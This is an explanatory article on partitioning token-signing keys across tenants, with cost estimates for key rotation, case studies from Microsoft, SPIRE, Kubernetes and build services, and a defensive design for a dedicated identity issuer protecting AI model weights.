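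In the December 2025 draft from Galluzzo and Regenscheid, the limits on a key's lifetime depended partly on custody, though the final guidance replaced those limits. The draft's example of a single-tenant arrangement, with a three-month limit, gave each tenant a separate key and a separate key-management service. In the example with a 30-day limit, signing services used common key management across tenants. These examples suggest that 200 keys in one store would have been treated as shared keys.

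Abuhakmeh considers separate deployments for every tenant the strongest form of isolation, but too costly for most companies to operate. As a middle course, the invented platform could run ten signing services, each holding the keys of 20 tenants. If the total yearly chance of theft stays at 1% and one theft in ten takes everything in a single service, the expected number of exposed tenants is 0.01 × (20 × 0.1 + 0.9), or about 0.03, compared with 0.21 when one service holds the keys of all 200. The improvement disappears if the same administrator password opens all ten services.

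A customer can also keep its keys away from the cloud provider. Microsoft's *External key management for Azure Managed HSM is now in public preview* describes an option to hold a key in hardware outside Microsoft's data centres. An intruder who breaks into the provider's storage then can't steal the key from there. But if programs in the cloud can still use the key through the outside hardware, an intruder who breaks into those programs can use it too.

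### Microsoft's signing service since 2023

Since the 2023 theft, Microsoft has rebuilt its token signing to make keys much harder to copy. *Secure Identities* set out a plan to manage keys automatically with no human access, store them in hardware modules, protect them in memory, replace them at least every four weeks, and send alerts when a key behaves in a way that should be impossible. Microsoft also planned to block backups and automatic crash dumps from the signing environment.

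By September 2024, Microsoft had moved the access-token signing keys for both consumer accounts and Entra ID into hardware security modules, using Azure's Managed HSM service in the public and US government clouds (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing*, 2025). In April 2025, Microsoft announced that the consumer signing service was running on confidential virtual machines. According to Microsoft, about 95% of the virtual machines that sign Entra ID tokens had moved to confidential computing by November 2025. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026), by Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich, includes a slide that lists the company's "XKMS Token Signing Service" at 100%.

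A virtual machine is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server, the host, with others. On a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory so that the host and its administrators cannot read it. Before such a machine receives a key, it has to pass a check called attestation:

1. The processor produces a signed report that identifies the machine and the software it started with.
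2. An attestation service checks the report and issues a signed token about the result.
3. The key store compares the token with a release policy for the key.
4. If they match, the key store releases the key to the machine in encrypted form.

In 2023 Microsoft suspected that an intruder had found a key in a crash dump on its corporate network. Keeping keys in hardware modules would have prevented that. A thief who copies the virtual machine's disk or reads its memory from the host also gets nothing useful. Few intruders could get at keys stored in a hardware module, though *Secure Identities* goes too far in calling this "impossible", which is not true of any real device.

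Hardware protection does less against an intruder inside the virtual machine. Microsoft says the modules protect keys in storage and confidential computing protects them in use, so the signing software seems to work with the key in the machine's own memory. An intruder who takes over that software could then read the key, and could request signatures even without reading it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that confidential computing gives attackers more ways to get in than a dedicated module does, in exchange for better performance or lower cost. Russinovich lists protection against data theft from a compromised service as a higher level than the one where the slides place token signing.

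With attestation, the protection of 200 signing keys would also depend partly on one more key, which the attestation service uses to sign its reports. An example release policy from Microsoft names a regional attestation service whose address begins with "shared". Someone who stole that service's signing key could forge a report from an approved machine and, if they also had an account allowed to request keys, could probably get them released.

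A newer Azure design reduces the time that keys spend in ordinary memory. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* describes a small hardware module in each server that protects keys while programs use them. Azure's central services still manage the keys and set the policies, so an intruder who controls those policies is still a danger to many servers at once.

If a signing service may use 200 keys, an intruder who takes it over can use all 200, even if hardware modules and confidential machines prevent the keys from being copied. The number of tenants one intrusion exposes therefore also depends on which keys each service may use. Microsoft's key-partitioning objective includes restricting each group of keys to the right services, but its November 2025 summary does not give the number of keys each signing service may use.

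## The cost of running many keys

An operator has to store, publish, monitor and eventually replace each additional signing key. In their December 2025 draft, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend maximum periods of use, from which an operator can calculate the number of replacements. They recommend using a key for at most 30 days if it serves several tenants, and at most three months if it serves one. An organisation that runs its own identity provider on its premises can use a key for up to a year.

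Suppose the invented platform adds a third environment, called staging, where engineers rehearse each release before it goes into production.

| Arrangement | Keys in use | Longest use | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production key for all 200 tenants | 1 | 30 days | about 12 |
| A production key for each tenant | 200 | three months | 800 |
| A key for each tenant in production, staging and test | 600 | three months | 2,400 |

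The last arrangement has 600 issuers. Each normally publishes two public keys, the current one and either the next or the previous one, for a total of 1,200 public keys.

Under the final guidance, splitting a key into several no longer allows the operator to replace each one less often. If the platform's limit were 30 days, the 200 production keys alone would need about 2,400 replacements a year.

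### Why a key for one tenant can last longer

Galluzzo and Regenscheid advise operators to consider the sensitivity of what a key protects, how much it gives access to, and how exposed it is to theft. A shared key and a tenant key differ most in access and exposure.

Suppose a thief copies a key on its first day of use and nobody notices. If 200 tenants share the key for 30 days, the thief gets 200 × 30 = 6,000 tenant-days of access. Even if the operator uses a single tenant's key for 90 days, the thief gets only 90 tenant-days, about 67 times less.

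It would be reckless to keep a tenant's key in use for the 6,000 days (more than 16 years) that this measure alone would allow, because an old key has had more time to end up in a backup or a crash dump. Attackers were still able to open mailboxes with the key stolen from Microsoft's consumer system seven years after it was created.

The draft's one-year limit for on-premises systems is harder to justify. The draft assumes that the key serves one organisation and that key management does not cross system or trust boundaries. But the certificates stolen in the SolarWinds compromise also came from on-premises identity providers, and under a one-year limit a thief could read an organisation's email for up to a year.

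### The identity provider's costs

A replacement takes several steps. Transmit Security gives this sequence for the application keys on its Mosaic platform:

1. Create the new key and publish its public half, while the old key continues to sign tokens.
2. Wait until applications have fetched the new public key.
3. Start signing with the new key, but leave the old public key in the key set.
4. Wait for the longest token lifetime plus a margin.
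5. Disable the old key.

If applications refresh their stored keys once a day and tokens last an hour, each key replacement takes a little over a day. At 2,400 replacements a year, about seven would be in progress at any time.

Mosaic does all this automatically for the tenant-wide key but leaves it to the customer for application keys. Application keys have no grace period, so a customer who disables the old key too early locks out people with valid tokens. An application can have at most four keys, and they support fewer signature methods than the tenant-wide key. The extra work and fewer features give customers a strong incentive to keep using the tenant-wide key.

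Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that at least two people take part in manual key handling, particularly for valuable or long-lived keys. If each replacement occupies two engineers for half an hour, 800 replacements take 800 working hours a year, or about half of one person's job, compared with 12 hours for the shared key.

The operator also needs an inventory. The draft recommends recording each key's type and purpose, where the operator stores and uses it, and when it is due for replacement. According to its November 2025 progress summary, Microsoft has started to mark certificates with the tenant and cloud they belong to, so that staff can trace credentials that cross a boundary.

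Hardware costs depend on how many modules the operator spreads the keys across. If each tenant has its own key, each token still needs only one signature, so a single hardware module mainly needs room for more keys. Separate modules cost more. If the platform runs ten signing services, each with its own module and a spare in case of failure, it needs 20 modules instead of the two it would need if all ten shared one module and a spare.

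More keys also require more monitoring. Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest watching for tokens that name a retired key, because these can indicate misuse or wrong settings. With 2,400 retired keys a year, the operator would have to distinguish forgeries from the mistakes of many slow or badly configured applications. Microsoft keeps its identity audit logs for two years and covers the whole life of each current signing key, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024).

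Separate keys can make a theft easier or harder to recover from, depending on how many keys the thief takes. If the thief takes one tenant's key, the operator replaces that key and disrupts only that tenant. If the thief takes the whole store, the operator has to replace all 200 production keys at once. At half an hour each, this would take one pair of engineers 100 hours, compared with half an hour for a shared key. An operator with many keys therefore needs a tested way to replace them in bulk, even if it never expects to use it.

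### Applications that serve many tenants

Separate keys make little difference to an application that serves one tenant, because it still trusts one issuer and downloads one small key set. The extra work falls on applications that serve many tenants. The single payroll application for all 200 organisations, for example, needs a list of 200 issuers, and someone has to add an issuer whenever an organisation joins and remove it when the organisation leaves.

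The application also has to store 200 key sets and keep them current. One server product, described in HCL's *Managing the JSON Web Key cache*, refreshes each identity provider's keys before they expire, or every 15 minutes if the provider gives no expiry time. At the 15-minute rate, 200 issuers require 19,200 downloads a day, compared with 96 for a single issuer. The files are small, so the traffic matters little. It is harder to write code that keeps serving the other 199 organisations when one download fails.

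Storing keys from several issuers together can cause failures even without an attack. In *Multiple ext-jwt-signers with overlapping JWKS kids cause intermittent primary auth failures*, a user of the networking software OpenZiti reported that valid logins sometimes failed when two Microsoft Entra tenants were connected. Both tenants published keys with the same `kid` labels, and the software used the label to look up the issuer, so it could pick the wrong tenant. The problem never occurred with only one issuer connected. The remedy is the same as for the pooled key list described earlier.

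The user's explanation was that Entra tenants share a pool of signing keys. This is more direct evidence of the sharing that Wiz's analysis suggested, but it comes from only two tenants.

A single key set for everybody can grow too large for the services that download it. A customer of the identity product FusionAuth, posting as seanadkinson, reported this problem in *Memory-efficient way of retrieving /.well-known/jwks.json*. The customer's company had set up each of its own customers as an application, and had 2,983 applications and 8,375 keys. The published key set ran to about 100,000 lines, and a service that downloaded it ran out of memory. As a temporary fix, the company doubled the service's memory from one gigabyte to two.

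This company's thousands of keys may do nothing to contain a theft. If its services accept any key in the set for any customer's token, a thief who steals one of the 8,375 keys can forge tokens for every customer. Separate issuers would have solved both problems, because a service would download only the few keys that belong to the customer whose token it is checking.

Some software cannot use separate key sets. Camunda, which makes software for automating business processes, supported only one key-set address per issuer. Camunda's *multi jwks endpoints per issuer* describes identity providers that keep different signing keys at different addresses under the same issuer name. Tokens signed with a key from the second address failed. The proposed list of additional addresses would make the logins work, but if the software then accepts keys from every address for every token, it would undo any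 separation the identity provider intended.

### Partners who install keys by hand

Many SAML partners install certificates by hand, and an administrator has to repeat this whenever the key changes.

Separate keys can reduce this work, but only if the operator replaces each of them less often than it would replace a shared key. Suppose each of the 200 tenants has one such partner. If all the partners trust a shared key and the operator replaces it 12 times a year, they have to install 2,400 certificates a year. If each tenant has its own key and the operator replaces it four times a year, they install 800.

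Separate keys also let partners switch at different times, so a slow partner delays only its own replacement. With a shared key, one slow partner can hold up the replacement for the other 199, or lose access when the operator goes ahead. The Keycloak user who could not change a realm key without disrupting outside applications faced this problem. According to *Use different signing key and certificate pairs per configured client or IDP*, some applications would have needed new settings or a restart, and those running in a browser might have failed until people refreshed the page.

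Installing keys by hand can also make it difficult to overlap old and new keys. In *How to handle a JWT signing key rotation scenario?*, a user of the Kong gateway, which checks tokens before passing requests to other services, had installed one public key for an issuer. The identity provider changed its signing key every few weeks under the same issuer name. The user wanted the gateway to accept tokens signed with the old key until they expired, but believed it allowed only one entry per issuer. Without an overlap, each key change breaks some valid sessions, even if the identity provider has prepared it carefully.

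### SPIRE and the return to shared keys

SPIRE is open-source software that issues identities to programs instead of people. In *Secure Workload Identity with SPIRE and OIDC*, the job site Indeed describes using it to give programs temporary credentials for Amazon's cloud and other services. SPIRE groups programs into trust domains, which roughly correspond to partitions. The SPIFFE standard, on which SPIRE is based, strongly advises against using one key in several trust domains, because this can weaken the separation between staging and production.

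A company often runs several SPIRE servers in one trust domain so that the failure of one does not stop everything. Each server creates its own token-signing key, and all the public keys go into the same key set. Ten servers with two keys each would publish 20 keys. Users reported the growing key sets as a problem in SPIRE issue 4699.

Giving each server its own signing key does not limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, since applications accept any of the keys for the whole trust domain. It does let the operator withdraw one server's key after a break-in without invalidating tokens signed by the other servers.

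Witt's draft change 6537, *Allow JWT signing keys to be shared* (January 2026), would let the servers share their keys again. A maintainer replied that the project wanted to try this first with Amazon's key-management service, and doubted that SPIRE's way of marking a key as compromised would work for a shared key.

The work that followed shows that sharing has costs too. Indeed's *CLAUDE.md*, a set of instructions for an AI coding tool working on the company's copy of SPIRE, describes the main problems:

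- Each server gave its key a random label, so a shared key would have appeared in the key set once for every server. Indeed's version calculates the label from the public key, which gives the same result on every server.
- Each server also set its own expiry time, which still produced duplicates. The new version merges them and keeps the latest time.
- Two servers could create a replacement at the same moment. They now use a lock, and reuse any suitable key that is less than 15 minutes old.

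Indeed had not settled which server could retire a shared key or mark it as compromised, and expected the servers would need to communicate to decide. Sharing keys would therefore shorten the key set but complicate emergency replacement. For an operator whose applications can handle 20 keys, keeping the servers' keys separate seems better.

### Kubernetes clusters with their own issuers

Kubernetes is software that runs programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. Each cluster signs tokens for its own programs, so a company with 40 clusters can have 40 signing keys. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-740*, a proposal to let clusters use an outside signing service, the standard arrangement keeps the keys on disk, and the cluster's central server loads them only when it starts. Replacing a key therefore means restarting that server.

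When a company runs OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, on Azure with temporary credentials, each cluster gets its own issuer and key set. *Signing key rotation with Openshift Azure Entra ID enabled clusters*, a customer request to Red Hat, describes a customer who needed to replace the keys at least once a year to comply with payment-card security rules but found no procedure or tool for doing so. Red Hat plans a feature with the same goal.

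With separate issuers, an administrator also has to register each cluster's issuer in every cloud account that its programs use before the account will accept the cluster's tokens. If programs in each of the 40 clusters need access to 25 accounts, the administrator has to make 1,000 registrations. Amazon Web Services limits how many issuers an account can register. Its EKS Pod Identity feature avoids the registrations for clusters that Amazon manages, because each account trusts one Amazon service, which checks the clusters' tokens.

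A company without such a feature could cut its registrations to 25 by giving all 40 clusters the same issuer and key. But a thief who read the key from a test cluster's disk could then impersonate programs in every production cluster.

### How the work can make security worse

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had replaced its consumer signing keys by hand, and that this manual process contributed to the outage that led the company to stop replacing them in 2021. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* notes that the lack of automatic replacement was among the Board's main concerns.

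The Microsoft case shows that operators may stop replacing keys when a mistake can lock out a huge number of people. It is not evidence that having many keys makes them stop, since Wiz counted only eight Microsoft consumer keys on the public list.

Suppose one manual replacement in 500 causes an outage for everyone who depends on the key.

| | One shared key | 200 tenant keys |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements per year | 12 | 800 |
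| Time between outages, on average | about 42 years | about 7½ months |
| Tenants affected each time | 200 | 1 |
| Tenant outages per year | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Separate keys cause less disruption in total, but the engineers deal with outages much more often. A manager who sees three outages in two years might well stop key replacements, even though customers would be worse off with a shared key. That would leave 200 old keys in use. The operator can reduce the risk by trying each new procedure on a small tenant first, which is impossible when everyone depends on the same key.

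### Microsoft's progress on key partitioning

A May 2024 Microsoft document lists finer key partitioning as an objective but sets no numerical target for it (Microsoft, 2024). The document sets targets of 100% for two neighbouring objectives, on standard libraries and stateful token checks.

The September 2024 progress report covers hardware storage and automatic replacement in detail, but its section on identities has no entry for partitioning. In November 2025, Microsoft reported partitioning for many key types and also wrote, "Scope limited for sensitive keys." This probably means that Microsoft has restricted where sensitive keys are valid, but it could mean that the work has reached only some of them.

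That month, five of the whole programme's 28 objectives were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress, according to Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025). The summary page of Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) reports that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearing completion and twelve had made significant progress, but it does not name them. If the total was still 28, ten objectives were further behind, and partitioning could be in any of the four groups. Microsoft's July announcement does not mention partitioning either.

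A customer cannot tell from two years of published progress how much a stolen Microsoft key would give access to today. Knowing the percentage of keys that are partitioned would not be enough either, since an operator could partition 99% of its keys and leave one that works everywhere. A more useful figure would be the largest number of tenants for which any single key can sign.

### What automation removes and what it leaves

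Automation is an obvious answer to most of these burdens. A program that can replace one key can replace 200, and the operator has to write it only once. By September 2024, Microsoft had automated replacement of the access-token signing keys it had moved into hardware modules. Defakto's *signing key rotation* describes a commercial product for program identities that replaces each deployment's keys on a schedule. Operators can also retire a set of keys early by marking it as "tainted".

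Some identity products lack built-in automatic key replacement. In January 2026, Łaskawiec compared Keycloak with the draft guidance in *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* and found that this feature was still a pending change. Operators could already write their own script, because Keycloak lets outside programs manage its keys.

For the identity provider, automation removes nearly all of the 800 working hours in the earlier example and makes it practical to replace every key after a large theft. However, a faulty program could break logins for all 200 tenants in one night, so the operator should replace the keys in small groups and have the program stop when logins start to fail. The program's account also needs protection, since an intruder who gains control of it could replace any tenant's key with their own.

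Automation at the identity provider saves relying parties less work than it saves the provider. Their owners still have to maintain lists of trusted issuers, make sure applications fetch new keys in time, and register new clusters. A partner who installs certificates by hand gains nothing from the automation, and may have to install them more often if the provider starts replacing keys every month.

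An operator can find some of these applications before they cause an outage. After publishing a new key, it can check its logs to see which applications have downloaded the key set. Any that haven't within a day or two probably have a fixed copy of the old key, and the operator needs to contact their owners before it starts signing with the new one.

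## A dedicated key for systems that can reach model weights

An extra signing key is easiest to justify when it protects something whose theft the owner cannot undo. At an AI company, that is usually the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute every answer. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that a thief could run stolen weights on outside computers, bypassing its monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic can suspend an abusive customer because the customer's prompts pass through its servers, but it couldn't cut off someone running a stolen copy.

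After a key theft, an operator can withdraw the key and issue another. If model weights are stolen, training a new model does not disable the old one, and nobody can verify that the thief has deleted every copy. Legal takedown requests might help in some cases. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose owners can respond to such requests. A government with its own data centre could ignore them. This problem eases a little over time because stolen weights lose value as better models appear.

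A thief can copy model weights quickly. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about 27 minutes. Replacing the signing key every 30 days, or even every day, would do little to stop a thief who needs it for only half an hour.

### Which attackers to plan for

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It pairs five categories of attacker with five security levels.

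| Level | Attackers that the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy opportunity |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) translates the top level into requirements for data centres. It describes these last attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

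The Cyber Safety Review Board linked the group that used Microsoft's stolen key in 2023 to the Chinese government, which places the group near the top of the scale. A company that aims for SL4 should therefore expect attackers who know how to use a stolen signing key.

RAND's report lists 38 ways to attack weights, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI’s Brain* summarises in nine categories. Forged tokens fit best under compromised credentials. Another category is running unauthorised code, for instance through an unpatched flaw in a server. A dedicated signing key does not protect against this, so it can only be one part of the defence.

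Weights suit a separate partition better than most company secrets do. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up report, contrasts them with the techniques behind AI progress, which are spread across code, documents and conversations. A company can keep its weights in a few places and control all access to them, but its research ideas will mostly stay in email and shared documents, which the ordinary corporate key still gives access to.

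### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

In May 2025, Anthropic described the security measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, and hopes eventually to set the limit low enough that it would detect a thief before the copy was complete. At ten megabits per second, the two-terabyte file above would take more than 18 days to copy. The limit also works against forged tokens, because it restricts the amount of traffic regardless of who seems to have requested it.

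OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists similar protections for unreleased weights, including encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company had removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environment and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions people hold all the time. The company had also designed its network controls so that one compromised program could not by itself give unauthorised access to other internal networks.

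Neither company mentions a separate token-signing key for systems that hold weights, though either may have one.

Anthropic also lists single sign-on among its access controls but doesn't say which system checks the physical security key. If the corporate identity provider checks it and reports the result in a token, a thief with the corporate signing key can forge that token. If the system guarding the weights checks it directly, the thief also needs the physical device.

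The 2025 measures were not meant to stop state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights. Anthropic has since revised the underlying policy several times, and lists version 3.4 as taking effect in July 2026. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of that model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which does not describe the improvements.

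### One issuer for every route to the weights

An AI company's corporate identity provider might use one key to sign tokens for 400 applications, from email to expense claims. To keep a thief with that key from getting any of its model weights, the company would start by listing every system through which someone could reach them.

| Route | How it leads to the weights |
|---|---|
| Storage | Holds the files, including versions saved during training |
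| Decryption service | Unlocks encrypted files |
| Training cluster | Holds weights in memory while researchers run their own code |
| Inference cluster | Loads weights to answer prompts |
| Build pipeline | Produces the software that runs on both clusters |
| Backups | Hold second copies, sometimes under older access rules |
| Administrator consoles | Can change permissions, copy disks and inspect memory |

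Running a model in a partner's cloud creates a second set of the same routes to its weights, and adds the partner's own administrators as another. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, including separation between systems and approval for access.

The company then sets up a second identity provider, the weights issuer, with its own key, and configures every system in the table to trust only that issuer.

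The weights issuer needs its own signing service and administrators, because an intruder in a signing service shared with the corporate issuer could use both keys. Engineers can test the boundary between the two issuers with a corporate test key, as they would test a boundary between tenants. They should also check that every system that can reach model weights refuses a genuine corporate token.

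Customers and most employees still need to use the models, and they should not need a weights token for this. They can log in to a gateway that passes prompts to the inference cluster and returns only the answers. The gateway has its own credential from the weights issuer, which allows it to submit prompts but not to read files or run commands. An intruder who takes over the gateway can then misuse the model but cannot simply download it. (With enough prompts, the intruder could still train an imitation, so the gateway should also limit how many it passes on.)

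### How the corporate key can still open the weights

With this arrangement, no system that holds weights accepts a corporate token directly, but the thief may still get in through a trust chain, in which one system grants access based on a token from another. If the company lets the weights issuer accept corporate tokens to spare its researchers a second login, it recreates the weakness of the manufacturer's two federated tenants. The thief can forge a corporate token that names a researcher and claims the researcher used a physical security key, then exchange it for a genuine weights token. Requiring a second person's approval doesn't prevent this if that person can log in with a corporate token, because the thief can forge that token too and approve the request.

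Requiring a separate login at the weights issuer closes this route, but account recovery can reopen it. When a researcher loses a security key, the help desk might send a reset link to their corporate email. A thief with the corporate signing key can read that email, follow the link and register a new security key. The company's account with its cloud provider may have the same weakness if the owner can reset the password by email. A safer method is to give each researcher two security keys at the start and require anyone who loses both to appear in person.

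Administrator groups form another chain from the corporate key to the weights. Suppose the weights issuer lets in anyone whom the staff directory lists under `weights-access`. A thief with the corporate key could log in as a directory administrator and add an accomplice, who would then log in to the weights issuer with a genuine security key. To prevent this, the company could keep the list inside the weights partition and let the directory remove people but never add them. Access would still end automatically when somebody leaves the company. A thief who controlled the directory could lock researchers out, but that would not expose any weights.

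A thief who has the corporate token-signing key can use deployment systems to bypass the weights issuer. If engineers use corporate logins to approve software for the inference cluster, the thief can approve a version that copies the weights after the cluster loads them with its own credentials. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to its most sensitive code, extra reviews for some of those changes, and signature checks in its build pipeline. Signatures from engineers' own devices would stop a thief who has only the corporate key, unless the thief could use a corporate login to add a new device to the list of approved signers.

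### Build services with many customers

Many companies build their software on a hosted service, which issues tokens so that its customers' build jobs can reach other systems. GitHub Actions, the build service of the code-hosting company GitHub, by default uses one issuer address for all customers on its public platform. The subject field identifies the customer's repository, the project folder from which the job runs. The relevant fields might look like this:

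```
{
  "iss": "https://token.actions.githubusercontent.com",
  "sub": "repo:example-ai/inference:ref:refs/heads/main",
  "aud": "weights-storage"
}
```

If storage accepts GitHub's issuer and checks only the audience, any GitHub customer can get in. The customer runs a build job in their own repository, asks for a token with `weights-storage` as its audience and receives a genuine one. Storage must also check that the subject matches the exact repository and branch it expects.

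The subject check doesn't stop someone who has stolen the build service's signing key, because the thief can write `example-ai` into the token. By trusting the issuer, the AI company has exposed its weights to the theft of a key that another company guards and many other customers depend on. GitHub lets some business customers add their name to the issuer address but, as on any shared platform, a separate name would limit the damage from a key theft only if it came with a separate key.

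The company can keep the hosted build service but deny it access to the weights partition. The build job leaves the finished program in storage outside the partition. A release system inside the partition collects the program, checks the required signatures and installs it. Systems in the partition then don't need to accept the build service's tokens.

The program could still contain malicious code, because whoever controls the build can alter it after the engineers have reviewed the source. For software that handles weights, the company could build the same source again on its own machines and compare the two results. This requires a build process that produces identical files each time, which can take a lot of work. The small program that loads the weights would be a good place to start.

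### Finding every chain

The blast radius of the corporate key includes everything at the end of these chains, not just the 400 applications that accept its signature. The company can work it out by writing down each step as a rule. A plus sign means that the thief needs both things:

```
corporate key                        -> corporate email
corporate key                        -> approver's login
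corporate email                      -> new security key for a researcher
new security key + approver's login  -> weights token
weights token                        -> weights storage
```

A thief who starts with only the corporate key can reach the weights in four rounds of adding whatever the rules allow. The first round gives the thief corporate email and the approver's login, the second a new security key, the third a weights token and the fourth the weights. The thief can satisfy both halves of the fourth rule with the same stolen key, even though the rule appears to rely on two independent people.

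Now suppose the company moves account recovery to a desk that researchers must visit in person. The third rule disappears, and the calculation ends after one round with corporate email and the approver's login. If someone then remembers that corporate logins can also approve software for the inference cluster, two more rules put the weights back within reach:

```
corporate key           -> approved inference software
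inference software      -> weights
```

The company has to break every path from a stolen corporate signing key to the weights, but the calculation covers only the paths its engineers know about. The company could also give testers a working corporate signing key in a realistic test copy of its systems, with a dummy weights file to steal. The testers may well find a path the engineers missed, such as one through a forgotten support tool.

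### What stops which thief

Three remedies protect against different thefts. The first is to have the user prove possession of a hardware security key directly to a system in the weights partition. That system sends a random number, the device signs it with a private key that never leaves the device, and the system checks the signature against a public key it already has on file. The second is approval by another person, who signs the specific request with their own device. The third is a session record, which lets storage confirm with the weights issuer that it issued the token, as in the stateful design that the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended.

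The table assumes that the weights issuer would otherwise accept corporate logins, and that storage keeps its own list of researchers' and approvers' devices.

| Remedy | Thief has the corporate key | Thief has a copy of the weights key | Intruder controls the weights issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights issuer checks the hardware key | Stopped | Gets in | Gets in |
| Storage checks the hardware key | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
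| Storage checks the second person's approval | Stopped unless that person is fooled | Stopped unless that person is fooled | Stopped unless that person is fooled |
| Storage checks session records | Gets in | Stopped | Gets in |

Session records and a hardware check at the weights issuer together protect against theft of either the corporate key or the weights key. The hardware check is needed because a thief with the corporate key can obtain a genuine weights token, which has a genuine session record. Someone with the weights key can avoid that check by forging a weights token without logging in, but the forged token has no session record. The two measures do not stop an intruder who controls the weights issuer.

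Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the hardware check at storage as an "RP-bound authenticator" (RP stands for relying party). With this kind of authenticator, the application takes a user's attributes from the identity provider but authenticates the user itself. They consider it too inconvenient for most uses, but viable for high-risk resources or where possible token forgery is a reason to distrust the identity provider. Model weights meet both conditions. A check at storage does not protect weights already in an inference server's memory, so the consoles for those servers need the same check.

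Session records are more practical for this partition than for a large platform. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that central session management has traditionally been seen as too slow for large decentralised systems and a poor fit for programs that call other programs, but a few hundred researchers and a handful of clusters would generate few lookups. In a related design they describe, the identity provider gives the user only a temporary reference, which the application exchanges for the token directly with the provider. A forger who has only the signing key has no valid reference to present.

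Programs need different treatment from people, because nobody is there to touch a security key when a training job restarts overnight. For such cases, Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest checking whether the calling server is registered, whether it is on an approved network and whether the request fits its usual behaviour. The storage system could keep a list of the servers in each cluster and require each one to prove its identity with a built-in hardware key. An intruder who controls a registered server would pass these checks, so the storage system should also limit which files each server can read.

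### Why binding a token to a device does not stop a forger

Some systems bind each token to a key on the user's device. The identity provider writes a short hash of the device's public key into the token, usually in a field called `cnf`, for "confirmation":

```
{
  "iss": "https://weights-login.example.com",
  "sub": "researcher-41",
  "aud": "weights-storage",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the device's public key" }
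}
```

The device must prove that it holds the matching private key whenever it presents the token. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot do this, and cannot replace the hash without breaking the signature.

A thief with the weights key can easily get around the `cnf` check. The thief creates a new key pair on their own laptop, writes the hash of its public key into `cnf` and signs the token with the stolen weights key. The laptop holds the matching private key, so it can provide the proof that storage requires. Every check passes because storage relies on the token itself to identify the trusted device.

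Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that device registration ensures that forged tokens work only from particular devices or network addresses. This is true only if the application compares the device with a register that the forger cannot change. Storage could keep one hash per researcher, for example, and refuse any token whose `cnf` field differs:

```
    if token.cnf.jkt is not registered[token.sub]:   reject
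```

The thief would then also need the researcher's device. But if the company manages the register through a web page that accepts corporate logins, a thief with both the corporate key and the weights key can add a laptop to the register.

Smart-card certificates leave a forger the same opening if an application accepts any certificate named in a signed token. If the application also requires the certificate to come from the company's own certificate authority and name the right researcher, the forger must obtain such a certificate. The company must then protect the certificate authority as carefully as the weights issuer.

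### Objections to a separate partition

A small, valuable partition may help attackers choose a target, especially if the address of its discovery document contains the word "weights". The company can choose a less revealing name and make the address available only on its internal network, but a capable attacker will probably find it anyway. Using the corporate key for these systems would still be worse, because that key would be just as valuable to an attacker and 400 applications would also rely on it.

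The objection is stronger for people. If six administrators run the weights issuer, a foreign intelligence service has six people to bribe or threaten. Anthropic's 2025 standard placed such insiders out of scope. The company can reduce the danger by preventing any administrator from changing the weights issuer or its lists alone. A small partition is also easier to monitor. Anthropic uses decoys to detect intruders, and a fake researcher account would work well here because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to it.

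Emergency access is a more serious problem. If the weights issuer fails, inference servers that are already running can continue, but any server that restarts may be unable to load its model. Engineers will be tempted to add a rule that accepts corporate logins during an outage, which would let a thief with the corporate key reach the weights by causing one. It is safer to keep a few emergency hardware keys in separate safes, require two people to use one, and alert the whole security team each time. Getting to a safe takes time, so the company should practise the procedure and keep a second copy of the weights issuer running elsewhere.

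Researchers may also need access so often that approvers start clicking "approve" without reading. If 200 researchers each make five requests a day and each request takes two minutes to review, the approvals take more than 33 hours of work a day. But most research does not require a person to copy the weights. A researcher can submit an experiment that runs inside the training cluster and returns only measurements. If approval is needed only for copying weights out or opening a command line on a machine that holds them, there might be ten requests a day, or 20 minutes of work. The experiments still need limits on what they can send out, because a researcher's code could hide weights among the results.

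A dedicated key for systems that can reach model weights seems worth the inconvenience for a company whose unreleased weights might interest a foreign government. A company with 15 employees and a model that anyone can download does not need one.

### One weights key or several

The company could go further and give training, inference and storage separate issuers and keys. This would cost more to run, and the benefit would depend on what each cluster is allowed to read from storage.

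| Stolen key | One key for all weights systems | Separate keys, but every cluster may read every file | Separate keys and restricted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for inference | All weights | All weights | Models now in use |
| Key for training | All weights | All weights | Models now in training |
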